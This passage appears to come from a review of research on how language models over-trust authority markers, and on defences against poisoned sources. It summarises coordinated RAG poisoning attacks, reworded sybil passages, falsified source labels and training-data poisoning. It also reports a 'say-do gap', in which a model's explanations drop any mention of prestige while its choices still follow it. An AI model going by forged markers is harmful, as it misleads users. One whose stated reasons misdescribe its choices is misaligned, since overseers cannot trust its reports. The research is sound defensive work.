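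The models could not tell from the text which version was valid, but most made good use of a short statement about the version's status. This was an easy form of the task, because the researcher supplied the statement and it was true. An agent reading laterally would have to find such information and decide whether to believe it.

Deciding what counts as confirmation is difficult. As a last resort, Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. That is sensible for an obscure book, but a fabricated reference would also pass once enough authors had copied it. An agent investigating bixonimania in 2025 would have found several documents that seemed to confirm one another. It would have had to notice that they all led back to the same invention to count them as one source. If it had required an independent source, it would probably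 have found none until *Nature* reported the hoax.

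## Changing how models weigh documents

Even when a checker confirms that a reference, journal or DOI is genuine, a model may give it too much weight. Researchers have tried to change how models weigh these markers of authority with instructions, further training, voting rules and cleaner training data. A good defence would reduce belief in false documents that carry them without reducing warranted trust in real scholarship. Most of the experiments measure only whether misplaced belief falls.

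A model that ignores sources altogether can lose accuracy, as results from Mammen and colleagues show. They gave a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, multiple-choice questions from medical exams and added a line naming the answer that a board-certified physician favoured. The model scored 54.3% without the line, 92.4% when the physician favoured the right answer and 18.7% when the physician favoured a wrong one. These figures imply that the model would score about 85% with a physician who is right 90% of the time, and that the line raises the average score as long as the physician is right more than about 48% of the time.

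Mammen and colleagues also reduced this deference by changing the models' internal activity. They recorded a model's activity on correct answers written in the style of a professor and in the style of a high-school pupil, then subtracted the average difference from its activity while it answered questions. This improved its performance when an expert endorsed a wrong answer. The subtraction would presumably also make correct endorsements less useful, so whether it is worth doing depends on how often the experts are right.

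### Telling a model to ignore prestige

The simplest defence is to tell the model what to ignore. Jinadu and colleagues repeated their test of paper recommendations with two such instructions. In the mild one, they told the model to judge only the technical contribution and not to consider fame, institution, h-index or citation counts. In the strong one, which began "CRITICAL INSTRUCTION", they told it to ignore all prestige signals and judge the abstract alone.

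| Instruction | Picks changed by swapping metadata | Explanations that mention authority |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Mild | 41.9% | 13.4% |
| Strong | 31.4% | 7.6% |

The strong instruction reduced the flip rate in all eight models. The mild instruction raised it slightly in the three frontier models: from 21.2% to 26.0% in GPT-5.4, from 27.6% to 32.0% in Gemini 3 Flash and from 26.4% to 28.8% in Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of these increases is statistically significant by itself, though the three together are. Naming the markers might have drawn the models' attention to them. The mild instruction also leaves out the venue, which had the most weight in the researchers' pilot.

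Inflated metadata changed 21.8% of picks with the neutral prompt and 21.0% with the strong instruction. Jinadu and colleagues conclude that instructions help models resist swapped metadata but not inflated metadata. Nearly all of the changes with inflated metadata may instead be due to chance, which would leave little effect for an instruction to remove. In that case, the strong instruction cut the effect of swapping beyond chance by more than half, from about 22 points to about 10.

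The explanations improved much more than the choices. Under the strong instruction, mentions of authority fell by 76%, while changed picks fell by 29%. Jinadu and colleagues call this difference a "say-do gap". Someone who checked only the explanations would think the instruction had almost solved the problem.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* reports an even weaker effect. Telling models not to favour any particular source when choosing among news articles barely changed their preferences and sometimes strengthened them. But the models did follow instructions about what to look for. Telling GPT-4.1 Nano to put price first when choosing an Amazon seller raised its choice of the cheapest offer from 48.4% to 70%. It may work better to tell a model what makes a paper suitable than to list what it should ignore.

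An instruction meant to prevent one kind of change can also cause another. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave fact-checking models evidence from sources labeled HIGH or LOW for reliability, then swapped the labels without changing the evidence. They held that a label may affect a model's confidence and whether it searches further, but not its verdict. Stating this rule in the prompt made verdicts change more often after the swap in 14 of 15 comparisons, and in one model the rate rose from 8.9% to 20.0%. Almost all of those changes were to or from "not enough information". The prompt had also advised models to search further when they had only low-trust evidence, so the changes came partly from models following that advice.

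A developer who wants a model to ignore prestige completely can leave the metadata out of the prompt. No marker can then mislead the model, but the model also can't detect that a paper comes from a predatory journal.

### Judges that criticise their own verdicts

Yin and colleagues tested two remedies for judges that favour answers with invented citations. One is a warning about the bias before the judge compares the answers. The other, self-debiasing, adds a critique afterwards:

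1. The judge compares two answers and picks one.
2. The same model receives its choice, without its earlier reasoning, and analyses whether the bias influenced it.
3. The judge compares the answers again with this critique in front of it.

| Judge | Accuracy with no remedy | With a warning first | With self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
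| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Both remedies helped every judge, and the warning helped more. Claude initially got 106 of the 500 questions wrong. Self-debiasing corrected 28 of these and the warning corrected 62. In a typical failure, the critique correctly identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still labelled the verdict unbiased because the chosen answer was relevant to the question. A model can evidently detect a fake citation and still give an answer credit for it. The critique also needs some guidance, since Claude's accuracy rose no higher than 80.8% when the prompt mentioned only "any systematic bias".

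Yin and colleagues found little loss of accuracy elsewhere. Across three judges and seven kinds of bias, self-debiasing lowered the score in one of 21 cases. Warnings lowered it in seven, by at most 1.8 points. Self-debiasing takes more computing time because the judge has to write a critique and decide again.

However, the test can't show whether the judges still gave good citations appropriate weight. The citations were always in the wrong answer, so a judge that rejected every cited answer would have scored 100%.

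### Training models to discount labels and repetition

Training meant to improve a model can make its verdicts depend more on how reliable a source is marked to be. Su and colleagues trained two small fact-checkers with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. After training, swapping the reliability marks changed more of the larger, eight-billion-parameter model's verdicts on every dataset and prompt. In the main test, the share of verdicts that changed rose from 10.5% to 15.0%. The reward did not depend on the marks, but every training claim with a LOW source happened to be false, so the marks helped to predict the right verdict.

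Their remedy shows the model each training claim twice, once with the original marks and once with HIGH and LOW swapped, and rewards it for giving the same verdict both times. In the four-billion-parameter model, this reduced verdict changes by 7% to 35% in four of six settings without lowering accuracy. It had no detectable effect in the larger model. Where it worked, it mainly prevented switches to and from "not enough information". It did not reduce outright reversals, such as accepting a claim and then rejecting it because every trusted source is now marked as distrusted.

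A model that never took a source's standing into account would sometimes reach the wrong verdict. One claim in the test was that people did not practise social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. A model accepted the claim when a Facebook page with contrary evidence was marked LOW, then correctly rejected it when the mark was changed to HIGH. Su and colleagues' rule counts this change as an error, though a careful reader might also take a page more seriously on learning that it was reliable. They acknowledge that other rules are defensible.

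*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) applies a similar idea to judges, training them on controlled variations of answers so that they learn to separate quality from the cues that accompany it. Its measurements also show why a remedy must do more than lower the flip rate. Adding various cues to 4,504 comparisons changed 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts from correct to wrong and 291 from wrong to correct, a net loss of 93 correct verdicts, or about 2% of the total.

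Schuster and colleagues used training to stop repeated text from outweighing a better source. They made two copies of Gemma 3 4B. One, the teacher, stayed fixed, while the other, the student, learned to give the teacher's answers even when the prompt repeated one of the conflicting tables:

loss = 0.2 × D(T(U), S(U)) + 0.8 × D(T(U), S(R))

Here T and S are the answer probabilities of the teacher and student, U is a prompt without repetition, R is the same prompt with one table repeated, and D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term keeps the student's probabilities close to the teacher's on prompts without repetition. The second term, which has four times the weight, penalises the student when repetition changes its probabilities. A further 200 training steps then used only the first term.

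The training examples named newspapers and individuals as sources, while the test used government agencies and social media users. When the model compared a government table with an unsourced one, repeating the unsourced table shifted its preference by 45.9 points before training and 9.55 points after, a reduction of 79.2%. Without repetition, its preference for the government table fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, or 72.5% of the original. When the other table came from a social media user, its preference for the government table rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points.

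This is the best evidence that training can remove one unjustified influence on a model while leaving most of its trust in sources intact. The results come from one small model, and the researchers also prompted it to consider credibility, so training alone may achieve less. The student model also learns whatever preferences the teacher model has, including any excessive trust in respectable journal names.

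### Weighing sources by their reliability

Another approach takes the weighting out of the model's hands. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely at first, and that several sources answer independently, each with a known probability r of being right. A source that answers yes multiplies the odds of yes by r/(1 − r), and one that answers no divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns this into a vote in which each source has the weight

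w = log(r/(1 − r))

A source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20 (using natural logarithms), and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Suppose that an article with a ranking badge says the herbal extract shortens colds, and three ordinary websites, each right 60% of the time, say it doesn't. The websites would win a simple majority vote, but the result of a weighted vote depends on how often articles with that badge are right.

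| The badge | True r of the article | Weight for yes | Weight for no | Probability that yes is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.22 | 73% |
| Forged | 0.5 | 0 | 1.22 | 23% |

If the badge is forged and the article is no better than a coin toss, the article deserves no weight. A system that still assumes the article is 90% reliable will be 73% confident of an answer that has only a 23% chance of being right. Even without forgery, overestimating the article's reliability can reverse the result, because the three websites should outvote it if its true reliability is below about 77%. The websites' combined weight also depends on their being independent. If two of them copied the third, all three together would deserve a weight of only 0.41.

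Many systems use a rougher version of this idea. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a fixed score for its type: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.50 for blogs, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. In a test with ten health questions and 120 documents, the share of relevant documents in the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. But across the 50 top-five results for all ten questions, the number of planted false documents fell only from 16 to 14, and it rose for two of the questions.

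The planted documents were labelled accurately, which made them easier to demote. Suppose the article on the herbal extract has a similarity of 0.90 and a genuine review has 0.80. The article scores 0.27 when labelled as AI-generated, and the review scores 0.76 when labelled as peer-reviewed. If the article is also labelled "peer-reviewed", its score rises to 0.86 and it ranks first. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that an attacker could falsify a label this way. The scoring can also penalise a sound paper with missing metadata, which would count as an unknown source and get less credit than a blog.

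### Estimating reliability from agreement

A system that doesn't trust badges can try to learn how reliable each source is. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, do this by comparing sources with one another:

1. Have a model answer a set of factual questions separately from each source's documents, with the option of saying "I don't know".
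2. Give every source the same weight and choose an answer to each question by a vote.
3. Score each source by how often it agrees with the chosen answers, ignoring questions on which it had nothing to say.
4. Change the weights to match these scores, vote again, and repeat until the weights settle.

They give each source a weight of Nw − 1, where w is the source's estimated reliability and N is the number of sources. The logarithmic weight is zero for a source that is right half the time, but their questions can have many possible answers, so their weight is zero for a source that does no better than a random pick among N answers.

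In one example, two of six sources give November 2018 as the date a television series returned, one gives November 2017, and three give no answer. A simple vote chooses 2018. The method had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 for the first two sources and 0.89 for the third. With six sources, these estimates give 2018 a total weight of about 1.5 and 2017 a weight of about 4.3, so the method correctly chooses 2017.

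Hwang and colleagues also tested the method on real claims, using Google News for comparison. It estimated that 17.5% of one politician's claims were true, close to the 16.5% based on fact-checkers' verdicts. It was less accurate for a social media account that shared breaking news (66.0% against 73.8%), because other sources had published less about those claims. Hwang and colleagues expect the same difficulty with specialised topics, which would include much of the scholarly literature.

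Like the logarithmic vote, this method assumes that the sources answer independently. If seven of nine sources repeated the same false answers, those answers would win the first vote, and each later round would give the seven sources more weight.

Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, tested coordinated attacks on two defences of this kind: RobustRAG, which gets an answer from each passage separately and combines the answers, and ReliabilityRAG, which looks for the largest consistent group of sources. For each question, they wrote three passages supporting the same wrong answer and added them to the candidates from which a retriever chose five. The retriever chose all three in 52.9% of cases, which made them a majority.

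| Defence | Attack success | Correct answers when there is no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 32.8% |
| RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG | 51.2% | 21.6% |
| CoordGuard, always removing a cluster | 16.7% | 19.2% |
| CoordGuard, removing only unusual clusters | 33.1% | 31.5% |

The attack succeeded against RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG 22.8% of the time when one false passage reached the model, and 59.1% of the time when all three did. These defences also reduced the number of correct answers to ordinary questions by about a third.

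CoordGuard, Li and colleagues' own method, looks for a group of passages that are unusually similar to one another and to the question, and removes the group before any passages reach the model. Always removing the group stopped most attacks, but the model then answered only 19.2% of ordinary questions correctly, little better than the 15.5% it got right without any documents. When the filter did harm, it had usually removed the only passages that contained the answer. Several genuine papers reporting the same result can look just like a coordinated attack. The more selective version is a better compromise, since it prevented over 40% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, with almost no loss of accuracy. Neither version can detect a false document that appears alone, because one passage can't form a cluster.

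Removing duplicates doesn't solve the problem either. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, gave a model ten passages, six of which supported the same false answer. The model gave that answer 4.0% of the time when the six were nearly identical and 22.8% of the time when they made the same claim in different words. A filter that compared words caught every nearly identical set but none of the reworded ones. A filter that compared meanings caught 85.8% of the reworded sets, but it also flagged 1.8% of genuine pairs of passages on the same topic. A stricter setting caught 98.6% of the reworded sets but flagged 12.1% of the genuine pairs.

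Identical copies still usually led the model to decline to answer or give some other wrong answer. The result also raises a doubt about Schuster and colleagues' training, which used exact repetition. A model that has learned to ignore a copied table may still count five rewritten versions of the herbal-extract article as five sources.

### Keeping false claims out of training

Developers can apply similar defences before training, such as source filtering, which limits the training data to collections they consider trustworthy. Alber and colleagues poisoned a text collection called The Pile with vaccine misinformation. Most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile come from PubMed Central and PubMed abstracts, according to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. Dropping the open web would therefore keep most of the medical material and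 exclude the pages that an attacker can edit most easily.

But a filter of this kind selects documents by where they appeared, so it has the same weakness as a reader who relies on venue names. It would exclude the blog posts about bixonimania but admit the journal article that cited the hoax. It would also admit retracted papers unless developers checked separately for retractions.

Alber and colleagues proposed an algorithm that compares medical statements in a model's output with the relations in a medical knowledge graph. It flags statements that the graph doesn't support as possible misinformation. The algorithm ignores authority markers. If a model repeated the herbal-extract article's claim and the graph had no link between the extract and shorter colds, the algorithm would flag the claim even if the article had forty references.

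*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines that catch rate with the share of flags that are correct, so about 80% of the flags must have been correct. The share of false alarms among the flags would be higher in ordinary use, where far less of the output would be harmful.

The check would do worst with new research. The algorithm can't tell a genuine discovery from an invented one if the graph contains neither, so it could flag a sound new trial for being new. Updating the graph automatically from published papers would reduce this problem, but it would also add claims from false abstracts like those Yang and colleagues used to poison a medical knowledge graph. The defence therefore depends on people deciding which findings to add.

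Developers could instead keep a false document and correct it. Mayne and colleagues found that putting the denial inside the claim works better than the separate warnings they tested in *Negation Neglect*, which had little effect. A model trained on "The extract does not halve the length of a cold" learns to predict the correction instead of the false sentence.

For retracted papers, developers would have to work out which findings to deny and rewrite them wherever they appear. A journal may retract a paper because of one faulty analysis or a problem with consent, so a program that negated every sentence would teach the model new errors. Leaving the paper out avoids that risk but doesn't help the model resist other documents that repeat the withdrawn findings.
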